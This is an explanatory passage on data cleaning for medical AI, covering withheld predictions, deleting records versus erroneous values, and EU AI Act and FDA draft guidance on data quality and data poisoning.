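Withholding a prediction protects patients only if something else can take its place. A doctor can choose a dose without the model, but an insulin pump must still set a dose, even if that dose is zero. The patients who get no prediction will also tend to be the unusual ones, so a hospital should record how often predictions are withheld in each patient group.

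Deletion is still reasonable for a value that is impossible and cannot be corrected, such as a child's weight of 580 tonnes, but the analyst can usually keep the rest of the patient's record. If each record has 20 values and each value has an independent 1% chance of being false, deleting every record with a false value removes 18% of the patients (1 − 0.99^20), while deleting only the false values removes 1% of the data.

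### Legal duties on data quality

Once the European Union's AI Act rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 10 will require the data for training and testing these systems to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers will also have to look for biases that could affect people's health or safety. Article 15 will require them to take suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

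These duties can conflict. A developer who deletes every unusual record may remove more errors but leave the data less representative of rare patients. Article 10 does not require perfect data, so a developer could instead keep doubtful records and document how it handled them.

The US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected and cleaned their data and report how well a device works for different groups of patients. It also lists data poisoning as a security risk. Results by group can reveal harm from cleaning only if the test data still include the unusual patients. If a manufacturer applies the same outlier filter to the training and test data, the patients whom the model serves worst may be missing from both.
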